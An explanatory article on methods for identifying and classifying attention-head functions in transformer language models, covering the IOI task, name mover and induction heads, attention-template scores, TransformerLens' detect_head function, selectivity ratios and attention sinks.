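# Methods for identifying and classifying attention head functions

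## What an attention head does and what a role claim says

An attention head is a small component of a transformer, the neural network behind almost every large language model. Heads move information between positions in a text. For example, when a model completes a sentence with a name that appeared earlier, some head has usually moved that name forward. A small model has around a hundred heads, and a large one has thousands. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out the algorithms inside trained networks, have named many heads by function, such as induction heads, previous-token heads and name mover heads. Each of these names implies several claims, and an experiment that supports one claim may not test the others.

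### From text to logits

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, the model family used in much of this research, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, called its embedding, and GPT-2 adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The result is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes a typical mid-sized Llama-style model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers at each position.

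Each layer contains a set of attention heads followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. Only the heads move information between positions. Both add their output to the stream, where it stays unless a later component writes something that cancels it. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the vector at each position into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The next token depends on the logits at the last position, which is the only one that can draw on the whole input because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions.

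The residual stream is a sum, so a researcher can multiply one head's contribution by the unembedding matrix to see how much that head alone raised or lowered each logit. A normalisation step just before the unembedding makes this slightly inexact. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) deals with this by folding all of the normalisation step except one scaling factor into the neighbouring weights.

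GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, 144 in all. The notation 9.6 means layer 9, head 6, counting both from zero; other papers write L9H6 or (9, 6) for the same head. *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of head types, numbers layers and heads from one, so this head would be layer 10, head 7 in its numbering.

### The IOI task and the logit difference

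Many studies of head roles use a single sentence pattern. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". They call the task indirect object identification (IOI). Mary is the indirect object (IO), and John, who appears twice, is the subject (S). The correct answer is the name that appears only once, so the model has to compare names at different positions and bring one of them to the final position. The sentences came from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects.

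The usual measure of success is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, here Mary's minus John's. Over 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small's logit difference averaged 3.56, and the model gave the indirect object the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes Mary about 35 times as probable as John. The indirect object's average probability was only 49%, because many words other than names can follow "to". Subtracting the logits cancels anything that raises both names equally, which is useful for studying how the model chooses between them. However, the measure therefore misses any head that only makes names in general more likely.

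The choice of measure can change the conclusion about a head. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) took five heads that attend to the subject's name in the open model OLMoE 1B-7B and replaced their outputs with their averages. The share of prompts on which the correct name ranked first barely changed, but the logit difference fell from 3.95 to 0.95. Xu also reports that GPT-2 small prefers the indirect object in only 57% of IOI prompts, which contradicts the 99.3% reported by Wang and colleagues. The prompts are so similar that their wording is unlikely to explain the gap. Wang and colleagues used far more examples, and other groups have built on their account of the same model, so their figure is safer to use.

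### One head, step by step

A head has four weight matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O. It computes what it adds to x_i, the residual stream at position i, in five steps.

1. W_Q turns x_i into a short vector called the query, and W_K turns the vector at each position j, up to and including i, into a key.
2. The dot product of the query with each key gives a score for that position (models also divide by a constant, which the formulas below leave out).
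3. Softmax converts the scores into weights that sum to 1. The table of these weights for every pair of positions is the attention pattern, A.
4. W_V turns each x_j into a value, and the head averages the values using the weights.
5. W_O converts the average back to the width of the residual stream, and the model adds the result to x_i.

Elhage and colleagues point out that the four matrices only ever act in pairs, so that two products describe the head completely:

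A_ij = softmax over j of (x_iᵀ W_QK x_j), where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

output_i = Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j, where W_OV = W_O W_V

The first product, the QK circuit, determines where the head attends. The second, the OV circuit, determines what the head writes when it attends to a token. W_QK affects the output only through the attention pattern. (Papers that define the matrices as transposed put the transpose in a different place.)

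Suppose a head at the final "to" of the IOI sentence scores "Mary" at 2.08 and both "John" and a start-of-text token at 0, ignoring the other words. The exponentials are 8, 1 and 1, so the attention weights are 0.8 on "Mary" and 0.1 on each of the others. Suppose also that, at an attention weight of 1, W_OV followed by the unembedding would add 5 to the logit of the attended name and nothing for the start token. The head then adds 0.8 × 5 = 4.0 to Mary's logit and 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 to John's, favouring the correct answer, Mary, by 3.5.

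Reversing the sign of W_OV without changing W_QK leaves the attention pattern identical, but the head then pushes 3.5 towards John.

GPT-2 small contains real pairs of this kind. Wang and colleagues found three heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, that attend to the indirect object and raise its logit, and called them name mover heads. Two others, 10.7 and 11.10, also attend to names but lower those names' logits. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) measured the same heads again and confirms that both directly hurt performance on the task. A researcher who had only the attention patterns would have had no reason to put these two heads in a separate class.

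Knowing only what a head writes is no better. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny models on a symbolic version of IOI with six names. For heads this close to the input, one can multiply the embedding matrix W_E and the unembedding matrix W_U into the two circuits and get tables that run from token to token:

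QK table = W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E

OV table = W_U W_OV W_E

In a model with one head, the OV table showed clean copying, with each name raising its own logit. The model still failed because the head attended about equally to both names, giving each a probability of roughly one half. With two heads in the layer, the model had perfect accuracy. One head's output was closest to the sum of the two names, and the other's was closest to the right name minus the wrong one, so the wrong name roughly cancelled.

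With a full-sized vocabulary, each such table has about 2.5 billion entries, so researchers summarise the tables, for instance by their eigenvalues. More seriously, the token tables leave out the effects of earlier layers on later ones. By layer 9, the stream at "Mary" holds much more than the embedding of "Mary", because earlier heads and MLPs have added to it. An earlier head can therefore change a later head's query, key or value.

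### Five claims in one label

"Head 9.6 is a name mover" sounds like one statement. It contains at least five, and each calls for a different kind of test.

| Claim | Applied to 9.6 | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| Where the head attends | From the last position, mostly to the indirect object | Measure attention patterns over many prompts |
| What it writes | A higher logit for the name it attends to | Read W_OV, or multiply the head's output by the unembedding |
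| What depends on it | The model's preference for the right name | Ablation: replace the head's output with zero, an average, or its output on another input |
| Which components it acts through | The logits directly, with no later head in between | Path patching: change the head's effect along one chosen route only |
| Whether it does this on all text | The same behaviour far from IOI sentences | Repeat the tests on a broad sample of ordinary text |

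The evidence for the first two is good. On IOI sentences, the name movers give the indirect object an average attention of 0.59. To test what the heads write, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name after the first MLP, multiplied it by the head's W_OV and by the unembedding, and checked whether that name was among the top five tokens. It was more than 95% of the time for all three name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

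Neither number measures how much the model needs these heads. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. Attention metrics can also miss a head that matters. In *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with its user), ablating head 30.7 had a more sycophancy-specific effect than ablating any other head, but none of the study's six attention metrics had picked it out.

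Ablation also has limits. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) zeroed the heads of GPT-2 small one at a time on a copying task. Zeroing the five heads with the largest effects did far more damage than zeroing randomly drawn heads, and the result held up on fresh prompts (p = 0.001). There was less evidence that the damage was specific to copying. The five heads affected copying more than an unrelated arithmetic task, but this difference was barely distinguishable from that of random heads in the first run (p = 0.078) and even less so in a larger rerun (p = 0.274). The experiment therefore shows that these heads matter to the model's performance, but gives little support for calling them copying heads.

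The fourth claim, about routes, matters because two different arrangements can produce the same ablation result. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes both. In one, component A affects the output only through component B. In the other, A affects the output directly, while B reads A's signal and boosts or cancels it. Ordinary activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another, cannot distinguish the two arrangements, but path patching can. Wang and colleagues used path patching to show that head 9.6 acts directly on the logits and that a group of earlier heads steers its query away from John.

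Most published labels are weakest on the fifth claim. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that patching results hold only for the kind of prompts that produced them, and nearly all the evidence on head 9.6 comes from IOI sentences. The label "name mover" may be too narrow, because most of the name movers also helped to predict the next token in repeated sequences of random tokens, a task that does not require names.

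Wider testing showed that head 10.7's original label, "negative name mover", was accurate for IOI sentences but misleading as a general description. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied the head on OpenWebText, an open replica of GPT-2's training text, and found that its mechanism isn't specific to names. When earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared, the head attends to the earlier appearance and lowers that token's logit. They then deleted everything the head does except this mechanism and measured how far the model's predictions moved, using removal of the head's whole direct effect as the baseline. By that measure, the mechanism accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect.

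A reader may also take a role label as a stronger claim, that the head holds content that could be moved and used elsewhere. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) tested this on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. One case was head 0.0 in a Qwen model, on questions about adding and subtracting clock times. Removing a set of five heads that included 0.0 badly damaged these answers and did much less harm elsewhere. A simple classifier could read task information from the selected heads, and restoring 0.0's own output at the prompt positions repaired 82% of the damage. By the usual standards, this is strong evidence for an "addition" role. Quirke then copied the head's output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. This raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, but copying from a prompt that also asked for subtraction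 raised it by 1.338. The head was carrying general context from the prompt, little of it specific to addition.

Quirke concludes that a role claim should name the exact evidence behind it. For head 9.6, the claim might be "on IOI sentences, attends from the last position to the name that does not repeat, and raises its logit directly", which is clumsier than "name mover" but much easier to check. The transfer result does not rule out heads with portable content, because Quirke ran the full test on about 8 of 15 combinations of model and task, and had no known positive case of content carried by attention heads to show that the method would detect one.

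## Scoring attention patterns against a template

Where a head attends is the cheapest of these claims to check. The researcher runs the model on a well-chosen input, leaves the model unchanged, and gets a number for every head at once. Most searches for a known head type therefore start with the same four steps:

1. Choose a diagnostic input on which the type's attention would be easy to recognise.
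2. Write down a template: the positions that a perfect example of the type would attend to from each query position.
3. Average each head's attention at those positions to get a head score.
4. Set a threshold and label the heads that exceed it.

Researchers make these choices differently, so an "induction score" of 0.4 in one paper may describe a much stronger head than 0.4 in another.

### Three scores on one repeated sequence

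The usual diagnostic input is a block of random tokens followed by a copy of itself, such as A B C D A B C D. Take the second B as the query. Three common head types predict three different positions for it:

- A previous-token head attends to the token just before, the second A, at offset 1.
- A duplicate-token head attends to the earlier copy of the same token, the first B, at offset 4.
- An induction head attends to the token that followed the earlier copy, the first C, at offset 3. C is also the correct next token.

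For a block of P tokens, the offsets are 1, P and P − 1, so each type appears in the attention pattern as a diagonal stripe. When P is greater than 2, the stripes never overlap, and the three scores cannot add up to more than 1.

Suppose a head has the attention weights below. The rows are the four queries in the second copy, the columns are the positions they can attend to, and S is a start-of-text token placed before the sequence.

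| Query | S | A1 | B1 | C1 | D1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | D2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | | | |
| B2 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | | |
| C2 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 | |
| D2 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

Averaging along each stripe gives the three scores:

previous-token = (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.15) / 4 = 0.10

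duplicate-token = (0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05) / 4 = 0.05

induction = (0.60 + 0.50 + 0.60 + 0.50) / 4 = 0.55

In the last row the induction target is A2, because A followed D the first time. A head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.14 on all three types, so this head scores well above chance for induction and below chance for the other two. It counts as an induction head with a threshold of 0.5 but has no label with a threshold of 0.6.

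The head also gives a fifth of its attention to S, the first token. Many heads attend to the first token, often far more strongly. It then serves as an attention sink, a token that receives most of a head's attention when the head has little to contribute. How a score treats that attention matters a great deal.

### Prefix matching and copying

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by two behaviours on repeated random tokens. The head attends to the token that would come next if the sequence repeated (prefix matching), and it raises the logit of the attended token (copying). Each behaviour has its own score, and much later work follows these scores.

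To compute the prefix-matching score, Olsson and colleagues draw 25 random tokens, excluding the most and least common. They repeat the block four times and put a start-of-sequence token in front. The score is the average attention weight from each token to the induction targets in earlier copies, averaged over 10 such sequences. With blocks of 25, the targets lie 24, 49 and 74 positions back.

The printed text has two errors that could mislead anyone reimplementing the score. It describes the targets as tokens that "preceded the same token in earlier repeats", which would put them 26, 51 and 76 positions back. The paper's definition of prefix matching has a similar error, but adds that the head attends to the token that induction predicts will come next. A comment by Tom Lieberum, published with the paper, also gives the intended target. In the sequence A B … A, the head attends from the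 second A to B.

The other problem is that a literal average over query–target pairs cannot exceed 0.5. A token in the fourth copy has three targets, but its attention to them can total at most 1. The whole sequence has 75 queries with a target and 150 query–target pairs, so the average is at most 75/150. Summing each query's attention to its targets before averaging over queries restores a maximum of 1. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) uses an induction-matching score of the same kind, also with an ideal value of 1.

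The test sequences use random tokens because in ordinary text, a head could attend to an earlier word that would plausibly fit next, whether or not the current word had appeared before. In a random sequence, no token is a more plausible continuation than another, so a head can use only the repetition to determine where to attend. The sequences also include a start token because Olsson and colleagues found that without it, some heads that did prefix matching on real text got unusually low scores.

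The copying score measures the head's output. Olsson and colleagues run the model on 25 random tokens, this time without repeating them, and use the unembedding to get the head's effect on each logit. They subtract the mean change and set negative values to zero, which leaves only the logits that the head raises relative to the rest. Then they compute

r = (rise in the attended token's logit) / (rise in the logits of all tokens in the sample)

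According to the paper, r runs from 0, when the head raises only other tokens, to 0.5, when it raises only the attended one. It is then rescaled to run from −1 to 1, which amounts to 4r − 1. A share of a total would normally reach 1, so the maximum of 0.5 suggests that the denominator counts the attended token's rise twice. The test leaves out the start token, an omission the paper describes as a mistake.

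An induction head must both match prefixes and copy tokens. In models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that scored well on prefix matching but had a negative copying score, meaning they attended to the predicted token and lowered its logit. These heads would count as induction heads if scored only against the template. Otherwise, the two scores tend to be correlated, and in small attention-only models both correlate with measures computed directly from the weights.

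They compute their previous-token score on a different input, an example from the training data, which need not contain repetition. The score is the average of each token's attention to the one before it. They give no duplicate-token score.

The paper describes a continuum with a clear group of heads far above chance, and sets no single cut-off for any of these scores. Later studies that need a yes-or-no label have to choose their own thresholds. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) tests whether its "opinion heads", which respond to a cue naming an answer, are just induction heads. It averages the prefix-matching score over 30 random sequences. For copying, it compares the head's effect on the attended token with its effect on 512 random tokens that are absent from the sequence, and expresses the difference in standard deviations so that heads with large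 outputs gain no advantage. Seven of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pass both thresholds.

Researchers can also test a template by substituting it for a head's actual attention. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety lab, reported such a test in another comment published with the Olsson paper. In two-layer attention-only models, his group replaced a head's attention with an idealised version and compared the increase in loss with that from removing the head. Exact previous-token attention recovered 99% of the loss difference for previous-token heads. For induction heads, a template that allowed attention to the first token and to exact matches recovered about 65%, and adding matches on two consecutive tokens recovered another 10%. The previous-token template is thus a nearly full description of where those heads attend, while the standard induction template omits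 a good part of what induction heads do, even in very small models.

### The detect_head function

TransformerLens, an open-source Python library for studying the internals of language models, implements the procedure as a function called `detect_head`. Given a model, a text and a template T, the function runs the model on the text, compares each head's attention pattern A with T, and returns one score per head without setting a threshold.

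The source code, which TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/head_detector.py* (2026) reproduces in full, contains three built-in templates, each a square table of zeros and ones:

- `previous_token_head` has a one just below the diagonal in every row after the first.
- `duplicate_token_head` has a one wherever an earlier token is identical to the current token.
- `induction_head` is the duplicate-token table shifted one column to the right, so that each one marks the token after the earlier copy.

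The function builds the last two from the tokens in the text, so they work on any text with repeated tokens. Users can also pass their own table.

Two measures of fit are available. For a text of n tokens, they are

mul = Σ (A × T) / Σ A

abs = 1 − (1/n) Σ |A − T|

where the sums run over every entry in the tables and A × T multiplies them entry by entry. The default, "mul", is the share of the head's total attention that falls on the template. "Abs" penalises every departure from the template, including attention that is missing from a target. The documentation page, TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.head_detector module*, recommends "mul" for quick exploration and "abs" for precise tests. If a researcher predicts that a head gives 0.2 of its attention to one token and 0.8 to another, "abs" rewards a closer match. With a template that simply marks both tokens, "mul" gives the same score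 to a head that splits its attention 0.2 and 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, or 0.8 and 0.2.

"mul" divides by the total attention, including attention from rows where the template has no target. On S A B C D A B C D, only four of nine rows have an induction target, so a perfect induction head scores 4/9, or 0.44. On longer blocks repeated once, the maximum approaches 0.5. A threshold from a paper that averages only over the second copy would be about twice as strict with "mul".

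The options `exclude_bos` and `exclude_current_token` ignore attention to the first token and to the query's own position. With "mul", the function removes the excluded attention before dividing, so the score is a fraction of the remaining attention. With "abs", it ignores the differences at the excluded positions but doesn't rescale the rest. For most heads this makes little difference, but for heads that mostly attend to the sink it can reverse the conclusion.

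The table below gives induction-template scores for four imaginary heads on the nine-token sequence. The second is the head from the worked example. All four attend only to S during the first copy, where there is nothing to match.

| Attention in the second copy | mul, nothing excluded | mul, first token excluded | abs, first token excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 to the induction target | 0.44 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
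| 0.55 to the target, 0.20 to S, 0.25 elsewhere | 0.24 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.05 to the target, 0.95 to S | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| 1.00 to S | 0 | undefined (0/0) | 0.56 |

Once the first token is excluded, "mul" gives the third head the same score as a perfect induction head, because all of its small remaining attention goes to the target. "Abs" scores it barely above a head that never attends to the target. Which score is more useful depends on the purpose. A researcher looking for heads that might do induction on some inputs would want the third head on the list, but a report that gives its score as 1.00 should also state that the score describes only 5% of its attention.

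Two features of the code can cause silent errors. First, if the user passes a list of texts with a built-in template, the function calls itself on each text without passing the options along, so it uses "mul" and excludes nothing, regardless of the user's settings. Second, with "mul", the exclusions overwrite the stored attention pattern, so a user who supplies saved activations and reuses them later will find the first column or the diagonal already set to zero.

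### Selectivity: attention relative to a baseline

A raw attention share is hard to compare across inputs of different lengths. Giving a token 10% of the attention is below average in a text of eight tokens and remarkable in one of a thousand. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, therefore divides attention to the target by a baseline and calls the ratio selectivity. The printed formula is

selectivity = (attention to target positions) / (1 / (T − k))

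where T is the number of tokens in the context and k is the number of target positions. A head that attends evenly to everything has a selectivity of about 1.

The diagnostic input is 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens, each with the form filler, A, B, filler, A. Xu measures attention from the last A and scores every head for six classes:

| Class | Target, for a query at position t | Threshold for joining a circuit |
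|---|---|---|
| Induction | The token after an earlier occurrence of the current token | 50 |
| Previous-token | Position t − 1 | 100 |
| Duplicate-token | An earlier occurrence of the current token | |
| First-token | Position 0 | 50 |
| Self | Position t | |
| Local | Mean over positions t − 2 to t − 5 | |

A head belongs to the class in which its selectivity is highest, if that selectivity is at least 30. The higher thresholds select the heads that Xu then ablates as a group. The threshold for previous-token heads is higher because their selectivities are far larger. The first-token threshold of 50 comes from a companion paper, *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026).

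Assigning each head only to its best class can hide a second role. Head 11.14 in Pythia 410M has a first-token selectivity of 287 and an induction selectivity of 124, so its best class is first-token. Yet ablating this head, one of 384 in the model, halves accuracy on the induction task. Xu therefore counts any head with an induction selectivity of at least 50 as an induction head, whatever its best class.

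### Which denominator Xu used

The printed formula cannot have produced the published numbers. Attention to a single target is at most 1, so with 256 tokens the ratio cannot exceed 255. Xu reports previous-token selectivities of 27,776 for head 6.9 in a 124-million-parameter GPT-2-style model, 81,792 for head 3.2 in Pythia 160M, and about 98 million for head 3.5 in Pythia 1B. Even the first-token selectivity of 287 for head 11.14 exceeds the limit.

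The text describes the denominator as a "uniform-other baseline", and a table from a separate experiment, in which a small model had to recall a codeword from earlier in its input, shows what this means. Head 0.15 gave 0.268 of its attention to the codeword and 0.022 to its own position, with a selectivity of 95. Dividing 0.268 by 95 gives a baseline of 0.0028, and spreading the remaining 0.710 of the attention across about 250 other positions gives the same value. Head 0.14 works out the same way. The denominator is therefore the head's average attention to each other position, and it shrinks as the head becomes more focused.

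The companion paper on circuit formation supports this reading. Xu had to use 32-bit arithmetic for early versions of Pythia 1B because the baseline attention values were too small for 16-bit numbers, which made the ratios undefined. A constant baseline of 1/255, or about 0.004, would not have caused this problem, because 16-bit numbers can represent it.

If p is the share of attention on a single target and the rest counts towards the baseline, then

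selectivity = p / ((1 − p) / (T − 1)), so p = selectivity / (selectivity + T − 1)

For 256 tokens, the thresholds convert as follows:

| Selectivity | Share on the target, printed formula | Share on the target, measured baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 30 (any single-target class) | 11.8% | 10.5% |
| 50 (induction circuit) | 19.6% | 16.4% |
| 100 (previous-token circuit) | 39.2% | 28.2% |
| 27,776 (head 6.9) | Impossible | 99.1% |

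The thresholds are much less demanding than they look, since a head can reach fifty times the baseline and join the induction circuit with only about a sixth of its attention on the target. Very high selectivities, such as those of previous-token heads, exaggerate small differences in attention. A head with 99.1% of its attention on the previous token has a selectivity of about 28,000, while one with 99.7% has a selectivity of about 82,000.

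The conversion also depends on the length of the input. A selectivity of 50 corresponds to 44% of the attention in a text of 64 tokens but under 5% in one of 1,024, so a threshold of 50 means little without the length. The local class is harder to qualify for than the others because its score is a mean over four positions, and a head needs about 32% of its attention on those positions to reach a score of 30.

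The codeword figures suggest that Xu excluded the head's own position from the baseline, but it is unclear from the papers whether Xu also excluded the first token when it was not the target. If so, a head with 80% of its attention on the first token could reach an induction selectivity of 50 with only 3% on the induction target. Reporting the raw attention share next to the ratio would remove the ambiguity.

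### Where the thresholds come from

Xu chose the threshold of 50 by ablation. In Pythia 410M, 11 heads had an induction selectivity of at least 50, and zeroing them all cut accuracy on the synthetic induction task from 3.7% to zero. Xu then tried thresholds of 2, 10, 30, 50 and 100 on three models with about a billion active parameters. The heads above 50 accounted for 94% of accuracy in Pythia 1B, 95% in OLMo 1B and 100% in OLMoE 1B-7B.

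These percentages describe very small numbers of correct answers. Pythia 1B got 81 of the 2,000 sequences right (4.05%) before the ablation and 5 after it, while OLMo 1B went from 20 to 1. The models also differ in how sharply the threshold separates heads. In OLMoE, thresholds of 30 and 50 select the same four heads. Pythia 1B has no natural gap at which to set the threshold, since 50 selects three heads, 30 selects six and 10 selects eleven. Its accuracy reaches zero only when all eleven are ablated.

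Xu also scored heads against randomly chosen positions to measure how high selectivity gets by chance. In every model tested this way, the 99th percentile was below 2. A selectivity above 2 therefore shows that a head's attention to the target is unusual, and Xu suggests this threshold as a first filter before causal tests. It keeps 21% to 38% of all heads, which is far too many to label on this evidence alone.

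The same procedure extends to head types that make sense only for one task. For name movers on the IOI task, Xu divides a head's attention to the indirect object by its attention to the subject mention that receives more. For S-inhibition heads, the earlier heads that steer name movers away from the subject, Xu reverses the ratio and requires it to be at least 2. Both ratios compare attention to one name with attention to the other, rather than with attention to the rest of the text, so they can be high even when the head gives little attention to either name. A head that gives 0.2% of its attention to the indirect object and 0.01% to the subject has a name-mover score of 20, about the same as the top name-mover candidate in Pythia 1B. Xu guards against this for S-inhibition heads by also requiring at least 10% of their attention to be on the subject, but sets no such minimum for name movers.

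## When attention-pattern scores mislead

An accurate attention score can still lead to the wrong label. Attention sinks are the most common cause. Other causes are unusual test inputs and seemingly minor decisions about positions, thresholds and averages. Most of these problems show up in a second measurement that takes no more work than the first, so it makes sense to rule them out before running ablations.

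### Attention sinks hide other roles

In many language models, most heads attend mainly to the first token. When Xu labels each head by its best class, 54% of the heads in Pythia 1B, 78% in OLMo 1B, and at least 70% in both Pythia 410M and OLMoE 1B-7B are labeled first-token heads. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) get similar results in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a different rule, which requires a sink head to give more than 30% of its attention to the first token. They count 56% of the heads in Pythia 1B and 67% in Pythia 1.4B as sinks.

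Labelling a head by its best class hides its other roles, as with head 11.14 in Pythia 410M. Another method is to screen every head for one capability, whatever its best class. Xu tried both on this model, starting with the 30 heads whose output was most varied on a separate measure. Three of the 30 had an induction selectivity of at least 50, but best-class labelling identified only one head in the group as an induction head. The full screen found all 11 heads that met this threshold. Ablating all 11 lowered accuracy on the induction task from 3.7% to zero, while ablating three heads chosen by their best and second-best classes lowered it to 0.85%.

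Best-class labels are still a reasonable way to describe how a model's heads divide among classes, since they count each head once. A full screen finds only the capabilities the researcher thought to look for.

Attention sinks can hide a head's role in GPT-2 small too. On IOI sentences, head 5.8 attends most to the start token and next most to the token after the subject's first mention, which is where an induction head would attend. This second weight is below 0.1, too low to pass many thresholds. Wang and colleagues found the head because path patching showed that it affected the answer, and they called it a "fuzzy" induction head.

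The sink sometimes falls after the first token. The method in *Pattern-Based Matrix Analysis Under Permutations* (2026) compares each head's attention with nine geometric patterns and can reorder the tokens first, so it can detect a sink at any position. On 20 Wikipedia passages, the sink pattern was the best fit for 80% of head–passage pairs in Qwen2.5-7B. The sink was at a later position in a quarter of the passages, and with the tokens in their original order, fewer than 2% of the pairs on those passages matched the sink pattern. A template that marks only the first position would miss these sinks, and excluding the first token in `detect_head` would leave the real sink's attention in the score. A researcher can find the sink on a given input by adding up the attention that each position receives across all heads and looking for unusually high totals.

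### Heavy attention to a token that adds little

A head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors, so the effect of attending to a token depends on the length of its value vector as well as on the attention weight. Suppose a head gives 0.9 of its attention to the first token, whose value vector has length 0.1, and 0.1 to a noun whose value vector has length 1. The noun contributes a vector of length 0.10, slightly longer than the first token's 0.09, even though it receives a ninth as much attention.

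These proportions are realistic. Across the models in *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026), the first token's value vector was typically 0.05 to 0.30 times as long as others in the same head. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) reports a value vector close to zero in one first-layer head of Llama 3.1 8B. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) describes a direct test that set the first token's value vector to zero. In heads that gave this token more than 75% of their attention, the change left performance about the same or slightly better. Making the change in all heads at once caused only a negligible drop.

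Frequent tokens can cause the same problem as sinks. Kobayashi and colleagues found in 2020 that these tokens often get a lot of attention but have short vectors, as *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025) recounts.

Attention to the first token, a common attention sink, is not always a no-op, though many researchers treat it as one. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a sink with a long value vector can dominate a head's output. A head with a strong sink can also do useful work with the rest of its attention. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave Gemma-2 9B sums in which every answer was one too high (1+1=3, 2+2=5), so that the expected answer to 3+3 was 7. Ten heads had a clear direct effect on the choice between 6 and 7. Some of these, all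 in the last two layers, attend mainly to the start token and the current token, so a filter that discarded sink heads could have removed them.

The simplest correction is to multiply each attention weight by the length of the value vector, measured after W_O. This still ignores direction. *Contribution Weights* (2026) shows that a token with high attention may have a value vector that points away from the head's overall output, so that it partly cancels the others. Including the direction gives

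contribution of token j = A_ij × ‖v_j‖ × cos(v_j, output_i), where v_j = W_OV x_j

These contributions add up exactly to the length of the head's output, and a token that works against the rest gets a negative one.

For whole heads, *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) uses the average length of the head's output vector before W_O, then ablation to check that the head matters. Measuring the length after W_O is safer when comparing heads, because W_O can stretch or shrink the vector.

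### Random tokens and the two definitions of an induction head

Repeated random tokens make induction easy to see, but they are unlike almost anything in normal text. Whether a high score on them is enough to call a head an induction head depends on which of two definitions is used, as the blog post *Some common confusion about induction heads* explains.

Elhage and colleagues define an induction head by its mechanism. In a two-layer model without MLPs, a previous-token head in the first layer copies information about token A to the position of the next token, B. When A appears again, the induction head's query matches that information in B's key, so the head attends to B and raises its logit. Olsson and colleagues instead count any head that does prefix matching and copying on repeated random tokens, whatever its mechanism. Researchers can score heads for this behaviour in a model of any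 size, but a high score in a large model is not evidence of the two-head mechanism.

Even in a two-layer model, the mechanism turned out to be incomplete. Redwood Research tested it with causal scrubbing, a method that replaces every input a hypothesis treats as irrelevant with the corresponding activation from an unrelated text. If the hypothesis is right, the model's loss should barely change. The researchers used web text ending in tokens for which induction is especially helpful. Running the induction heads entirely on unrelated text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. They then measured how much of this difference each part of the standard account recovered:

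| Hypothesis about the induction heads | Loss difference recovered |
|---|---|
| Values depend only on the token embeddings | 90% |
| Keys depend only on the previous-token head | 79% |
| Queries depend only on the token embeddings | 51% |
| All three together | 35% |

The queries were the weakest part of the standard account. The induction heads also use the output of three other first-layer heads, which attend to copies of the current token. The researchers eventually recovered 89% by including these heads, the last three tokens instead of one, and some irregular behaviour of the previous-token head around quotation marks and articles. The 35% is hard to interpret because the measure is not a true fraction and can be negative. The blog post leaves open whether the standard account is mostly right but missing details, or describes only a small part of what these heads do.

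The behavioural definition has a different weakness. The post's author suspects that some heads do more complicated things in real text and fall back on induction when a random sequence provides no other useful information.

The name movers 9.6 and 9.9 are an example. Both are in the top 10% of GPT-2 small's heads for prefix matching and for copying, as are 5.5 and 6.9, which Wang and colleagues call induction heads. But on IOI sentences, the name movers move the answer, while 5.5 and 6.9 help to detect that the subject's name has appeared before and pass this on to later heads. The name movers' high copying scores are expected, but it is more surprising that they also attend to the induction target on random tokens. The fallback idea is a plausible explanation that still needs a direct test.

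Scoring heads on random tokens can also miss a head's role. Head 0.10 attends to the earlier copy of a repeated name, but it did not stand out when Wang and colleagues scored heads for duplicate-token attention on random sequences.

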